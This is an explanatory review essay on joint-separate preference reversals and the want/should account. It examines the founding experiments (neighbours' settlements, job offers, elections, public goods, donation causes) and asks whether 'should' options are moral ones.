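# Does comparing options side by side favour what people think they should choose over what they want?

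## What do "want", "should", "joint" and "separate" mean here?

People who see two options side by side sometimes prefer one, while people who see only one of the two options rate the other higher. Psychologists call this a joint-separate reversal. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked students what salary they would pay applicants for a programming job. One applicant had more experience and the other had better grades. Students who saw both offered the experienced applicant more, $33,200 on average against $31,200. Among students who saw only one applicant, the average offer was $26,800 for the experienced applicant and $32,700 for the one with better grades.

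Two years later, in *Negotiating with Yourself and Losing*, Bazerman, Tenbrunsel and Wade-Benzoni (1998) proposed that many reversals of this kind run in a predictable direction. They suggested that seeing options together moves people towards the option they think they should choose, while judging a single option moves them towards the one they want. The proposal makes one claim about how options are displayed and another about what the options are like. A study can be right about one and wrong about the other, so the two are best considered separately before looking at the evidence.

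### Joint and separate evaluation

In joint evaluation, a person judges two or more options while seeing them together. In separate evaluation, a person judges one option at a time, without seeing the others. The evaluation mode is whether people judge jointly or separately.

Hsee's study is a clean test of mode. He asked 112 students at the University of Illinois at Chicago to imagine that they owned a consulting firm, needed a programmer for a computer language called KY, and planned to pay between $20,000 and $40,000 a year. The two applicants had the same computer science degree from the students' own university. One had a grade average of 4.9 on a five-point scale and had written 10 KY programs in the past two years; the other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. One group of students saw both applicants, a second saw only the first, and a third saw only the second. All three groups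 answered the same question about salary.

To test for a reversal, Hsee compared the gap between the two applicants' offers in joint and separate evaluation. The offer to the experienced applicant was $2,000 higher than the offer to the one with better grades in joint evaluation and $5,900 lower in separate evaluation. The $7,900 difference between these gaps is statistically strong (p < .001), as is the gap in separate evaluation, but the gap in joint evaluation is weak (p = .1). The study therefore gives firm evidence that students' relative valuation changed with whether the applicants were shown together or separately, but weaker evidence that students who saw both preferred the experienced one.

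Most of the change came from the experienced applicant, whose salary was $6,400 higher when the other applicant was in view. The salary of the applicant with better grades was only $1,500 lower. The students' ratings of how clear an idea they had of what each number meant suggest why. On a four-point scale, grades averaged 3.7 and the number of KY programs averaged 2.1. Seventy programs means little until one sees that another applicant has ten. Explanations based on evaluability, or how easily a person can tell good values from bad without a comparison, start from this difficulty.

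Outside the laboratory, an evaluation can be partly joint and partly separate. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) give the example of a house buyer who tours several houses, turns them all down, and then considers new ones as they come up for sale. The later evaluations look separate because only one house is on offer at a time, but the buyer compares each new house with the earlier ones from memory. Hsee and colleagues therefore treat joint and separate evaluation as the ends of a continuum.

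Researchers use "separate" for two different experimental designs. In the pure design, which Hsee used, each person sees one option and never learns of the other. In the looser design, the same person judges several options in turn. The first judgement involves no comparison, but memory of earlier options may affect every later one. This would probably shrink the difference between joint and separate conditions, though by how much presumably depends on how memorable the options are and how much time passes between them.

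### Mode and scale

Experimenters can also change the kind of answer they ask for, often without meaning to. A person can choose an option, rate it, put a price on it, or say how happy it would make them. The kind of answer is called the evaluation scale. William Goldstein and Hillel Einhorn distinguished mode from scale in 1987, calling mode the "response method" and scale the "worth scale".

Psychologists knew about reversals caused by the scale long before they studied mode. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* describes an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. The safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24. The long shot gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. Gamblers chose the two about equally often, yet they set a higher selling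 price on the long shot about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% asked more for the long shot.

A reversal of this older kind can also occur when neither task is a choice. Goldstein and Einhorn found reversals between prices and ratings of attractiveness, and Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) likewise found that the rank order of gambles changed when people rated attractiveness instead of naming a buying price.

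A study can vary the mode, the scale, or both. Hsee varied only the mode. Every student named a salary, so the scale cannot explain his reversal. The earliest demonstration of a joint-separate reversal, which used a dispute between neighbours, varied both. Participants picked the more acceptable of two settlements when they saw them together, and rated each settlement when they saw it alone. That reversal could come from the comparison, from the switch between choosing and rating, or from both.

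### The want self and the should self

Bazerman and colleagues described inner conflict as a struggle between a "want self", which is emotional, impulsive and hot-headed, and a "should self", which is rational, thoughtful and cool-headed. The two selves are a metaphor for two ways of arriving at a preference, and the 1998 argument does not depend on their literally existing.

The metaphor has a long history. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, wrote about people who put the alarm clock across the room so that they have to get up to turn it off. In 1981, Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin proposed an economic theory of self-control in which a far-sighted planner conflicts with more immediate desires. In 1996, George Loewenstein attributed such conflicts to visceral factors, such as hunger and strong emotion, that can overwhelm people when they decide.

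The 1998 paper added the link to evaluation mode, arguing that a person deciding on a single option has less need to justify the decision, so feelings can influence it more. In *Harnessing Our Inner Angels and Demons*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2008) propose a slightly different mechanism. They argue that a direct comparison confronts people with a trade-off, which prompts them to weigh costs and benefits, whereas a single option contains no explicit trade-off. The two mechanisms differ because someone could weigh costs and benefits in private, without having to justify them to anyone.

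Neither version defines the should self as the wiser one. Bazerman and colleagues warned that a hunch may contain information that a person finds hard to put into words, and they treated disagreement between the selves as a signal to think harder.

### A definition in terms of utility

Words like "hot-headed" leave a good deal of room for argument about which option is which. Milkman and colleagues offered something tighter, using utility, the economist's term for how much good an outcome does the person who receives it. Of two options, W is the want option and S the should option if and only if two conditions hold:

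1. W gives more utility at once: u₀(W) > u₀(S).
2. S gives more utility over all future periods taken together: Σ δᵗuₜ(W) < Σ δᵗuₜ(S), where the sum starts at the first period after the present.

The discount factor δ is just below one, so later utility counts almost in full. The second condition applies to the sum, so S need not have the higher utility in every period.

Their example of pizza and salad can be illustrated with invented numbers and, for simplicity, no discounting. Pizza gives 10 units of utility tonight and nothing afterwards. Salad gives 4 tonight and then 1 unit a day for as long as its benefits last.

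| Option | Tonight | Later, in total | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pizza | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Salad, benefits last three days | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Salad, benefits last ten days | 4 | 10 | 14 |

Pizza is the want option and salad the should option in both cases, because pizza gives more utility tonight and salad gives more later. But pizza is the better choice overall if the later benefits last three days, and salad is better if they last ten. A daily discount factor of 0.99 barely changes this: the two salad totals become about 6.9 and 13.5. The labels depend on when the utility arrives. Finding the best option requires adding up all the utility, as Milkman and colleagues point out.

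The same example shows how people can choose wrongly. Milkman and colleagues draw on a model by the economist David Laibson in which people discount all future utility by an extra factor, β. Suppose β is 0.5 and the salad's benefits last ten days. Tonight the salad feels worth 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, less than the pizza's 10, so the person orders pizza. If the same person chooses next week's dinner today, all the utility lies in the future, so both totals are halved and the salad wins by 7 to 5. Timing alone can therefore reverse a preference between want and should, so a fair test of evaluation mode has to keep the timing fixed.

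Milkman and colleagues argue that when a small change of context flips a preference, one of the two contexts has probably led to a mistake, since the same option usually remains best in both. That seems right, but it doesn't show which context led to the mistake. Their argument that choosing the want option is the mistake rests on other evidence, such as a 1997 survey in which 55% of respondents said they were behind on their savings goals and 6% said they were ahead. Bitterly, Mislavsky and colleagues (2015), in *Want-Should Conflict*, agree that overindulgence is the more common error, but note that some people make the opposite one and deny themselves pleasures they would have been better off taking. None of this shows that joint evaluation leads to the better choice in a particular case.

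The definition applies only to pairs of options that conflict. If the salad also tastes better than the pizza, there is no want option. Bitterly and colleagues, who adopt the definition, concede that it leaves out the role of feeling in desire, which was central to the 1998 description. Researchers could also easily apply it after the fact, by calling whichever option did better in joint evaluation the should option. This is a risk with Hsee's applicants, since neither good grades nor long experience is obviously what an employer "wants" rather than what the employer "should" have. Milkman and colleagues avoided this problem in a study of film rentals by having survey respondents rate films or genres as wants and shoulds, then using those scores to predict how long customers kept the discs.

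The utility in both conditions is also the chooser's own. Milkman and colleagues count a vote for a petrol tax as a should option because the voter will later breathe cleaner air and feel proud of the vote. In the broader, everyday sense, a should option is the one a person thinks, on reflection, they ought to choose, for prudential or moral reasons. Prudential reasons alone can be enough, even when the option is the more selfish of the two.

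The distinction between joint and separate evaluation also matters for how developers train AI systems. A pairwise preference label records which of two AI answers, shown together, a rater preferred, and an absolute rating is a score that a rater gives one answer on a fixed scale. If the 1998 claim applies to these judgements, the choice of format could change how much training reflects raters' views of what an answer should be like. However, the two formats differ in their response scale as well as in whether answers are judged together or separately.

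## Which experiments led to the claim?

Bazerman and colleagues' 1998 paper is theoretical and reports no new experiment. They and other researchers had reported several joint-separate reversals over the previous few years, and the paper proposes that these result from a conflict between what people want and what they think they should choose.

The proposition is comparative: a should option does better against a want option in joint evaluation than in separate evaluation. If P is the share of people who favour the should option, the prediction is

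P(joint) > P(separate).

The prediction can hold even if most people favour the should option both times. For example, it holds if 90% favour that option when they see both and 60% rate it higher when they judge each alone. A full reversal is a stronger result, in which more than half favour the should option in joint evaluation and fewer than half do in separate evaluation. Reviewers tend to describe the founding experiments as full reversals, but the published counts for at least one of them show a weaker result.

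Milkman and colleagues attribute the effect to the explicit trade-off that people face only when they see both options. They argue that immediate feelings have more influence when people see a single option. Hsee and colleagues restate the claim in terms of attributes, proposing that people give more weight to the attributes they think they should consider in joint evaluation, and to the attributes they want to consider in separate evaluation. This version is easier to apply to experiments because a single option often has both kinds of attributes.

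Five experiments from 1992 to 1994 supply most of the early evidence. The table uses Milkman and colleagues' labels.

| Experiment | Should option | Want option | Question when seen together | Question when judged alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute between neighbours, 1992 | $600 for self, $800 for neighbour | $500 each | Which is more acceptable? | How acceptable is it? |
| Job offers, 1994 | Higher salary, but less than other new hires get | Lower salary, the same as other new hires get | Which job do you prefer? | Would you accept it? |
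| Election, 1993 | Candidate with a conviction who brings 5,000 jobs | Candidate with a clean record who brings 1,000 jobs | Who gets your vote? | How likeable is the candidate? |
| Private and public goods, 1993 | Cleaner air in Denver | A video recorder | Which is more valuable, or which would you pay more for? | How much would you pay? |
| Good causes, 1994 | Skin cancer check-ups for farm workers | Protection for Australian mammals | Which would you choose? | How much would you give? |

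In every row the question changes along with the display, so none of the five experiments isolates the effect of seeing the options together. Most of the want and should labels were added later, to options the experimenters had described in other terms, such as absolute and relative payoffs. Because the claim came from these results, they can't independently test it, but they can still show how large and regular the pattern is and whether the labels fit.

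### A better outcome with something unpleasant attached

The dispute between neighbours is the oldest of the five and the source of the best-known figures. In *Reversals of Preference in Allocation Decisions*, Bazerman, Loewenstein and White (1992) studied how much people care about what someone else receives. Participants took the role of one of two neighbours in a dispute over a vacant lot between their houses. In some versions the neighbours were dividing the money from a sale, and in others a tax bill. The experimenters varied how much the participant would get or owe, and whether the neighbour would get the same or more.

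One pair of settlements offered either $600 for the participant and $800 for the neighbour, or $500 for each. When participants saw both and said which was more acceptable, 75% picked the unequal settlement. When they saw one settlement at a time and rated how acceptable it was, 71% rated the equal settlement higher. This was a full reversal, with P at 75% in joint evaluation and at most 29% in separate evaluation.

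The equal settlement is worse for both neighbours. It costs the participant $100 and the neighbour $300, and its only advantage is that nobody gets less than anybody else. A simple model shows how strong an aversion to getting less would have to be to outweigh the money. Suppose a person values a settlement at their own payoff minus a penalty, α, for each dollar by which the neighbour's payoff exceeds theirs:

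- The unequal settlement is worth 600 − 200α.
- The equal settlement is worth 500.

The two settlements have equal value when α is 0.5. Most participants therefore rated settlements as if each dollar of disadvantage took more than 50 cents off a settlement's value, but chose between them as if it took off less. Bazerman, Loewenstein and White similarly described their finding as an instability in the weight people put on comparisons with others.

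Milkman and colleagues later labelled the $600 settlement the should option because the larger payoff brings more long-term utility. They labelled the equal split the want option because it spares the participant the immediate displeasure of getting less than the neighbour. These labels fit their definition if the displeasure is sharp and fades quickly. But the researchers inferred the displeasure from the payoffs, and a participant who believes that neighbours ought to split things equally would presumably swap the labels.

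The separate condition used the looser of the two designs, in which each participant rated several settlements in turn. This let the experimenters calculate that 71% rated one settlement above the other, but participants' memory of earlier settlements may have reduced the difference between the conditions.

In 1994, Bazerman, Schroth and colleagues tested the same conflict by giving master's students in business hypothetical job offers. In a typical pair, one company paid the student and all other new hires the same salary. The other paid the student more than the first did, but paid its other new hires more still. According to Milkman and colleagues, the vast majority preferred the better-paid job when they saw both offers. When they considered each offer alone, more of them said they would accept the job with equal pay. As before, the better-paid job counts as the "should" option because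 it pays more, and the equal-pay job counts as the "want" option because it avoids the hurt of earning less than one's peers.

Milkman and colleagues call this a replication, and the basic pattern did recur with a different story and a different question. Some of the job offers also varied in whether the company had fair procedures, so the pattern isn't confined to equal amounts of money. But the study closely follows the structure of the first one, again setting more money for oneself against fair treatment. It shows that the result doesn't depend on neighbours and vacant lots, but not that it extends to wants and shoulds in general, since both studies would come out the same way if comparison simply made people focus more on their own payoff.

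Lowenthal (1993) ran a voting experiment in which participants' own payoffs were not at stake. Participants considered invented races for the US Congress between a candidate who would bring 5,000 jobs to the district but had a misdemeanour conviction and one who would bring 1,000 jobs and had a clean record. The candidate with the conviction won more votes when participants saw the two together. Participants rated the candidate with the clean record higher when they judged each candidate separately.

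The want and should labels are harder to defend here. Milkman and colleagues don't explain why they call the candidate with the conviction the should candidate, though presumably it is because of the extra 4,000 jobs. The results are also weaker evidence of a reversal than they look. By their account, the separate ratings measured likeability, and someone can like one politician more but vote for another without being inconsistent. The two conditions would have been comparable if people had voted on each candidate alone, or rated likeability with both in view.

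### Public causes

The other two founding experiments came from a dispute about how to value the environment. Economists had begun surveying people on how much they would pay to protect a lake or a species, and lawyers used the answers to argue about damages in court. Psychologists who doubted that the answers measured economic value looked for cases where people's stated payments did not match their choices.

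In *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values*, Irwin, Slovic and colleagues (1993) asked people to value improvements in air quality and in consumer goods. The goods included a better camera or a better video recorder, according to Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic in *Valuing Environmental Resources*. In one task, people said how much they would pay for each improvement. In the other, they compared two improvements and said which was more valuable to them or which they would pay more for. Clean air did better relative to the consumer goods in the comparisons than in the stated payments. In an example from Hsee and colleagues, respondents overwhelmingly chose cleaner air in Denver over a video recorder, but most would pay more for the recorder when asked about each separately.

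This result is harder to explain away than the voting study's because one of the comparison questions was also about money. A person who says they would pay more for clean air than for a video recorder, but then names a higher price for the video recorder, has contradicted themselves.

Milkman and colleagues class public goods as shoulds and goods for personal use as wants. This matches ordinary usage, but the should option here is the unselfish one, while in the dispute between neighbours it was the one that paid the chooser more. Irwin and colleagues explained the result without either label, by combining two effects. The prominence effect gives the most important attribute extra weight in choices, and the compatibility effect gives extra weight to an attribute that matches the kind of answer people have to give. Asking for a sum of money favours the video recorder, perhaps because consumer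 goods, unlike clean air, come with prices.

*Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* (Kahneman and Ritov, 1994) contains the fullest published data from the founding experiments. In the summer of 1991, Kahneman and Ritov recruited 1,441 visitors to the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco, and paid them $2 each. Respondents read short, headline-style statements of problems, each followed by a one-sentence proposal for dealing with the problem. About half of the respondents imagined seeing each proposal on a tax form, as a cause they could voluntarily contribute to, and wrote down how much they would give.

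Most questionnaires ended with a page of direct choices between two proposals. Participants read that a limited budget sometimes forces a choice between desirable projects, so one has to wait. One pair consisted of free medical check-ups to address skin cancer among farm workers, and a fund for safe breeding areas for several species of Australian mammal that hunters had nearly wiped out.

Of the 103 people who chose, 72 picked the check-ups and 31 the breeding areas. Of the 112 people who stated contributions to both causes, 33 would give more to the check-ups, 36 more to the breeding areas, and 43 the same to each. The share favouring the check-ups fell from 70% in choice to 48% in contributions (leaving out the ties). This is a clear shift in the direction the proposition predicts (p < .01), but hardly a full reversal, because 36 against 33 is close to an even split.

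On average, people were actually willing to give more to the check-ups ($12.18) than to the mammals ($8.42), after Kahneman and Ritov capped very large answers at $100. The average can differ from the count because the count records only which cause gets more, not how much people give. Later accounts leave out this detail. Hsee and colleagues write that people were willing to contribute more to the mammals in separate evaluation, and they describe the joint task as a statement of contributions, although it was a choice.

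Ties complicate the comparison further. Nearly half of all answers to the money questions were zero, so many of the 43 people with equal contributions probably offered nothing to either cause. The contribution figures exclude these ties, whereas people asked to choose had to pick one cause. Still, ties don't seem to explain the whole shift. If the 43 had divided in the same proportions as the people who chose, about 56% of the contribution group would have favoured the check-ups, still well below 70%.

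Skin cancer and mammals were one of seven pairs that set a human health or safety issue against something people might value even if they never used it. The percentages below exclude ties.

| Health or safety issue | Other issue | Chose the health or safety issue | Would give more to the health or safety issue |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Lead paint in homes | Elephants | 73% | 54% |
| Skin cancer | Australian mammals | 70% | 48% |
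| Skin cancer | Dolphins | 72% | 45% |
| Multiple myeloma, a blood cancer | Coral reefs | 55% | 30% |
| Earthquake safety | Spotted owl | 50% | 25% |
| Toxic spills | Sharp drop in visibility in national parks | 68% | 40% |
| Carbon dioxide | Mild drop in visibility in national parks | 74% | 48% |

In every pair, the health or safety issue did better in choice than in contributions, by between 19 and 28 percentage points, and each difference is statistically significant. Kahneman and Ritov count any such difference as a preference reversal. The evidence is weaker if a reversal requires the majority to change sides, because no pair has a statistically clear majority for one issue in choice and for the other in contributions. For example, the lead paint programme beat the elephants on both measures, and the choice between earthquake safety and the spotted owl was an exact tie.

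Kahneman and Ritov also tested five pairs in which both issues were of the same kind, and found no significant shift between choice and contributions in any of them. For example, pine disease beat a threat to Spanish moss by 43 to 17 in choice and by 47 to 21 in contributions. So the shifts in the other pairs depended on something about setting human health and safety against wildlife or scenery.

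It remains unclear what that something is. Kahneman and Ritov predicted the pattern from the prominence effect, because they considered human health and safety more prominent than distant lakes and unfamiliar species. Milkman and colleagues classify the wildlife causes as wants because they have more immediate emotional appeal, and the health causes as shoulds because they matter more in the long run by most practical measures. The dolphin and elephant causes fit this description fairly well. A slightly hazier view in a national park has no obvious emotional appeal, yet the shift was as large there as anywhere else. The prominence effect fits the full set of seven pairs better.

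Other respondents in the same study rated the issues separately, without choosing between them. They expected slightly more personal satisfaction from contributing to the Australian mammals than to the skin cancer check-ups (2.45 against 2.31 on a scale from 0 to 4). That agrees with labelling the mammals as the want option, though the gap is small and each figure comes from roughly 50 or more people. But respondents rated the skin cancer problem as more important (5.22 against 4.98 on a seven-point scale) and gave much more support to government action on the check-ups (2.43 against 1.70 out of 4). People judging one issue at a time could evidently favour the should option as well, depending on what the question asked.

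The people who stated contributions answered about ten questions in a row, so they might have compared each cause with earlier ones. The instructions told them to consider each issue separately, and Kahneman and Ritov found almost no relation between the size of a contribution and its place in the questionnaire. This rules out a steady rise or fall in contributions, but not every comparison from memory. The people who chose between two issues had not seen either one earlier in their questionnaire, so the study shows differences between groups and does not show any individual reversing a preference.

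### Renting films in advance

Researchers who study want and should conflicts often mention a film rental experiment alongside these five. It looks similar at first because one group chose all its films at once and the other chose them one at a time. In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) offered people a list of 24 films, 14 highbrow and 10 lowbrow. Some participants picked three films at the start, one for each of three later dates. Others picked each film on the day they would take it home. The second group took significantly more lowbrow films and fewer highbrow ones.

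The people who picked all their films at the start were choosing for a future date, while the others were choosing for the same day, so the design confounds choosing together with choosing ahead. Even if highbrow films are shoulds, the result may therefore not be another case of joint evaluation favouring the should option. Read and colleagues predicted the result from the delay. They expected people to prefer "virtues" for later and "vices" for now, and these correspond closely to should and want options. They found the same pattern in a second experiment, where people chose between instant-win lottery tickets and tickets for a later prize draw.

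Milkman and colleagues describe a 1983 experiment in which delay alone had such an effect. George Ainslie and Varda Haendel offered people a hypothetical choice between $50 immediately and $100 in six months. Most people took the $50. When Ainslie and Haendel moved both payments back by a year, to $50 in 12 months or $100 in 18, most people took the $100. Everyone saw both amounts in both versions.

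The film experiment involved a second difference. In *Diversification Bias*, Read and Loewenstein (1995) had found that people who choose several things at once for later consumption pick a more varied set than people who choose each one just before consuming it. Someone who would pick a lowbrow film on each of three evenings might include one highbrow film for variety when choosing all three at once. A third of their choices would then be highbrow, although their view of what they ought to watch hadn't changed. Someone who would otherwise pick only highbrow films might include a lowbrow one for the same reason.

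Both groups also chose from a list of many films, so everyone was in joint evaluation in the sense relevant to the 1998 proposition. A third group that picked one film several days ahead would have helped to separate the effect of delay from the effect of choosing several films together. Comparing people who saw the whole list with people who saw one film each would have tested evaluation mode. The study therefore belongs with research on self-control over time, where Milkman and colleagues put it.

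In their own study of DVD rentals, *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman followed customers of an Australian online rental company over four months. Customers were more likely to return two films in reverse order if they had rented the should film (a documentary, say) before the want film (an action film, say) than if they had rented the want film first. They also kept should films longer, though this difference shrank as they gained experience with the service. Customers with both films at home could easily compare them and still tended to put off the should film, so having both options in view evidently isn't enough to make people choose the should option when the want option offers immediate pleasure.

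### Later tests of the same pattern

Several studies repeated parts of the founding experiments with other materials. In 1996 Sally Blount and Bazerman tested the conflict between absolute and comparative pay while recruiting participants for an experiment. Hsee and colleagues report that people again evaluated the two kinds of payoff inconsistently, which extends the result beyond imagined neighbours and employers. In a 1993 study of salaries, Hsee compared a higher total that fell from year to year with a lower total that rose. People slightly preferred the higher total when they saw both, and favoured the rising salary when they saw one alone. People again gave money more weight when they compared the options, this time relative to the pleasant feeling of an improving income.

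The most useful follow-up to the work on public causes came from Kahneman, Ritov and David Schkade, who returned to multiple myeloma among the elderly and cyanide fishing around Asian coral reefs. According to Hsee and colleagues, people who saw both problems considered the disease more important and expected more satisfaction from contributing to that cause, while people who saw the problems separately rated the reefs higher on both measures. Unlike the five founding experiments, this one seems to have kept the questions the same while changing whether people saw the problems together. The result is hard to reconcile with a simple division between a should self that compares and a want self that feels, because the comparison changed what people thought would feel good.

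These studies make it unlikely that the early results came from a quirk of one questionnaire. But they are not fully independent, since Bazerman worked on the 1992, 1994 and 1996 studies of pay and fairness, and Kahneman and Ritov worked on both studies of health and wildlife. They also don't show that the want and should account is the right explanation. A year after proposing it, Bazerman reviewed the same evidence with four colleagues in *Explaining how preferences change across joint versus separate evaluation* (1999), and discussed three competing explanations for the shift.

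## Is the "should" option the moral one?

The should option paid the chooser more in the neighbours' dispute, but it was the unselfish option in the choice between a video recorder and cleaner air. People commonly use "should" in both senses, as in "I should take the better offer" and "I should think of others". So even if comparison reliably favours should options, it may not favour moral ones.

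### Three senses of "should"

Someone who says they should do something may mean that it serves their long-run interests, that morality requires it, or that they could defend it to other people. One choice often meets all three standards, as when a parent saves for a child's education, but sometimes they conflict. Bazerman and Gino (2012), in *Behavioral Ethics*, point out that ethical decisions commonly set the decision maker's well-being against that of others, and mention that whistleblowers risk losing their jobs. Suppose an engineer learns that her company is selling an unsafe product. Keeping quiet may be best for her career, while morality presumably requires her to report it. Whether she could defend keeping quiet depends on the audience, since a colleague with a mortgage might accept her reasons but an injured customer would not.

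The 1998 paper mainly uses "should" in the prudential and defensible senses. Bazerman and colleagues describe the should self as rational and cool-headed, but these traits concern how a person decides, not what they value, and a swindler can have both. Having to justify a decision brings in other people's standards, but these aren't always moral. A manager who has to justify a purchase to the finance department will mostly look for a good price.

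The definition that Milkman and colleagues proposed ten years later is purely prudential, because it counts only the chooser's own utility. Oddly, this means that someone who spends a dull evening forging receipts for a tax return instead of watching television has picked the should option, if they enjoy the money for years, nobody finds out and the guilt is mild. It also means that giving up a pleasant evening to help a stranger isn't a should option if the helper gets nothing from it later.

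Their examples are less strict than their definition. One of the three researchers says that when she wants to see a romantic comedy and her spouse wants an action film, she gives way about half the time, though she is tempted to be selfish. Here the selfish choice is the "want" option, whereas in the neighbours' dispute the larger payoff for oneself is the "should" option. The definition can cover both cases if giving way makes the marriage happier later, but then the reason for giving way is no longer the spouse's pleasure.

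Rogers and Bazerman's *Future Lock-In* (2008) counts both moral and prudential choices as "should" choices. In four experiments on donations, public policy and self-improvement, people were more likely to pick should choices that would take effect in the distant future than ones that would take effect soon. Delay therefore favoured both giving money away and improving oneself, although the two aims are quite different. Rogers and Bazerman attribute this partly to the should self operating at a more abstract level, where people think more about an action's purpose than its details. That may be why prudential and moral choices sometimes follow the same pattern, since health and justice are both general purposes, unlike the taste of a pizza. But these experiments tested delay, so they don't establish that comparing options side by side affects both kinds of choice in the same way.

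Research on unethical behaviour makes the moral sense of "should" explicit. UXmatters' *Designing Ethical Experiences* (2008) quotes ethics researchers who include in the should self both ethical intentions and the belief that people should act on ethical principles. They associate the want self with self-interest and a relative disregard for ethics. By this definition, a participant who passes up an equal split to get more money seems closer to following the want self, the reverse of the earlier label for the same choice.

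### Which way did comparison move people?

The five founding experiments can be sorted by direction. The last column of the table is an informal judgement, not a measurement.

| Experiment | Option that did better in comparison | Should option | Option an ordinary reader would probably call more ethical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute between neighbours | $600 for self, $800 for neighbour | The same | $500 each |
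| Job offers | Higher salary, but less than other new hires get | The same | Equal pay, if either |
| Election | Candidate with a conviction who brings 5,000 jobs | The same | Unclear |
| Private and public goods | Cleaner air in Denver | The same | Cleaner air |
| Good causes | Skin cancer check-ups for farm workers | The same | The check-ups, narrowly |

The "should" option did better in side-by-side comparisons every time, though researchers applied most of the "should" and "want" labels afterwards. The "should" option matches ordinary moral judgement much less consistently.

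Clean air is the best case for a moral reading. In a footnote, Hsee and colleagues suggest that people who had to choose may have felt it would be selfish to gain a trivial benefit for themselves at the expense of everyone in Denver. People who put a price on clean air faced no such trade-off, and may have thought only about what the air was worth to them. If so, the comparison changed whose interests people considered, which is a clear moral effect. This is still a conjecture, but researchers could easily test it by asking people in both conditions whose benefit they had in mind.

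The health causes are less clearly the moral option. A donor gains nothing material from either the check-ups or the protection of mammals, so the choice is between two ways of helping others. Milkman and colleagues do use moral language about a similar pair, writing that most people feel more obliged to save people from malaria than to save baby polar bears. Most readers would probably agree, but someone who thinks the loss of a species is uniquely bad would not, and that view is just as moral.

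In the neighbours' dispute, by contrast, Bazerman and colleagues found that comparison shifted people towards their own payoff. If equality is the moral attribute here, comparison reduced its influence.

However, the unequal settlement is better for both neighbours. A utilitarian, who judges actions by the total good they produce, would normally favour it because it gives the two of them $1,400 rather than $1,000. Some participants may therefore have chosen it partly for the neighbour's sake. A different pair of settlements would help to settle this: $600 for oneself and $300 for the neighbour, against $500 each. Self-interest favours the first, while equality and the total both favour the second. If seeing the options side by side still moved people towards the $600, generosity could not be the reason.

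Comparing the job offers side by side also moved people from equality towards their own pay, but this is a weaker counterexample. An applicant who turns down the better-paid job gives up money without changing what any other new hire earns. Equal pay may make one company the more ethical employer, but it's not obvious that the applicant has a duty to work there. In the neighbours' dispute, by contrast, accepting a settlement creates the inequality.

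In the election, both choices have moral considerations in their favour. A voter may think that lawmakers ought to obey the law, or that 4,000 extra jobs matter more to the district than a minor offence. The candidate's conviction may also matter practically, as a sign of how the candidate will behave in office. Comparison shifted people from judging a candidate's character to judging what the candidate would achieve. Whether that is a shift towards morality depends on the moral theory, and perhaps on the offence.

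So only clean air clearly fits the idea that the "should" option is the moral one, and the health causes fit it loosely. The two experiments on pay and fairness, which contributed most to the want/should account, are evidence against it.

### Is fairness a "want"?

A defender of the moral reading could reply that equality was not the moral attribute in the neighbours' dispute. Participants who rated the equal split higher may have been acting on resentment at coming off worse, rather than on principle. When they compared the options, they may have noticed that this resentment would cost them $100.

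The design does not rule out this reply. Someone who believes in equality should also object to inequality in their own favour, but the neighbour never received less than the participant. Hsee and colleagues suspect that people find unequal treatment especially unattractive when it favours the other party, which sounds more like resentment than principle. People's sense of what they deserve is also unreliable. *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman, 2019) cites a 1996 finding that most people who negotiate over scarce resources take more than others think they deserve, without realising it.

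But unfairness is still a moral consideration even when people feel strongly about it. Someone who learns that her employer pays her less because she is a woman will be angry, and her anger is a response to a real wrong. Most people feel something similar when an employer cheats a stranger. If strong feeling made a consideration a want, compassion and guilt would be wants too, and hardly anything that people care about morally would be left for the should self. Some of the job offers set pay against fair procedures, and an applicant who objects to an unfair procedure is objecting to more than how much a colleague earns.

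Some evidence on bargaining suggests that both sides are partly right. In an ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Rees and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment by Richard Larrick and Sally Blount, who changed only the description of the actions. People were more generous, and more willing to accept unfavourable terms, when the instructions described each person as claiming an amount than when they described accepting or rejecting an offer. If people cared only about how equally the money was divided, the wording should have made no difference. They may also have cared about how the other person was treating them, since it is easier to feel insulted by an offer than by a claim. Being treated badly is both a personal grievance and a moral matter.

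To help separate resentment from principle, the neighbours' experiment could include settlements that give the participant more than the neighbour. It could also ask people with no stake in the dispute to judge settlements between two strangers. These outsiders have nothing to resent, so if they also favour equality more when they see one settlement at a time, resentment alone can't explain the pattern.

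Even if the reply is right, it doesn't support the moral interpretation. If people preferred equality only out of resentment, then comparing the options moved them from acting on resentment towards choosing a larger payoff, which is sensible but not a moral improvement.

### Thinking one should, and doing it

The founding experiments leave open whether people really hold two separate views of the same choice. In *What we want to do versus what we think we should do*, O'Connor, De Dreu and colleagues (2002) examined this in three studies. They found that the want self and the should self were distinct, and that behaviour was more closely linked to the want self, which was also the one that was inconsistent over time. Taking a want or a should perspective could significantly affect what people did.

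The last finding matters most for the 1998 claim. If taking a should perspective can change behaviour, comparing options might also change it by prompting people to take that perspective. This is an inference, because none of the four findings concerns seeing options together. The findings also don't show that the should self is a moral one. In the paper's opening example, a person knows they should avoid credit card debt but wants to splurge on one more purchase, which is a matter of prudence.

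*The Ethical Mirage* (Tenbrunsel, Diekmann, Wade-Benzoni and Bazerman, 2010) applies the distinction between the want self and the should self to ethics. Its model, as Rees and colleagues restate it for negotiations, has three phases. Before a negotiation, people think about their principles and predict that they will behave ethically. During it, they ask what makes sense for them at that moment, and the want self often takes over. Afterwards, their values guide their memory, so they recall having behaved better than they did. They can therefore go on thinking of themselves as ethical without noticing that their behaviour fell short.

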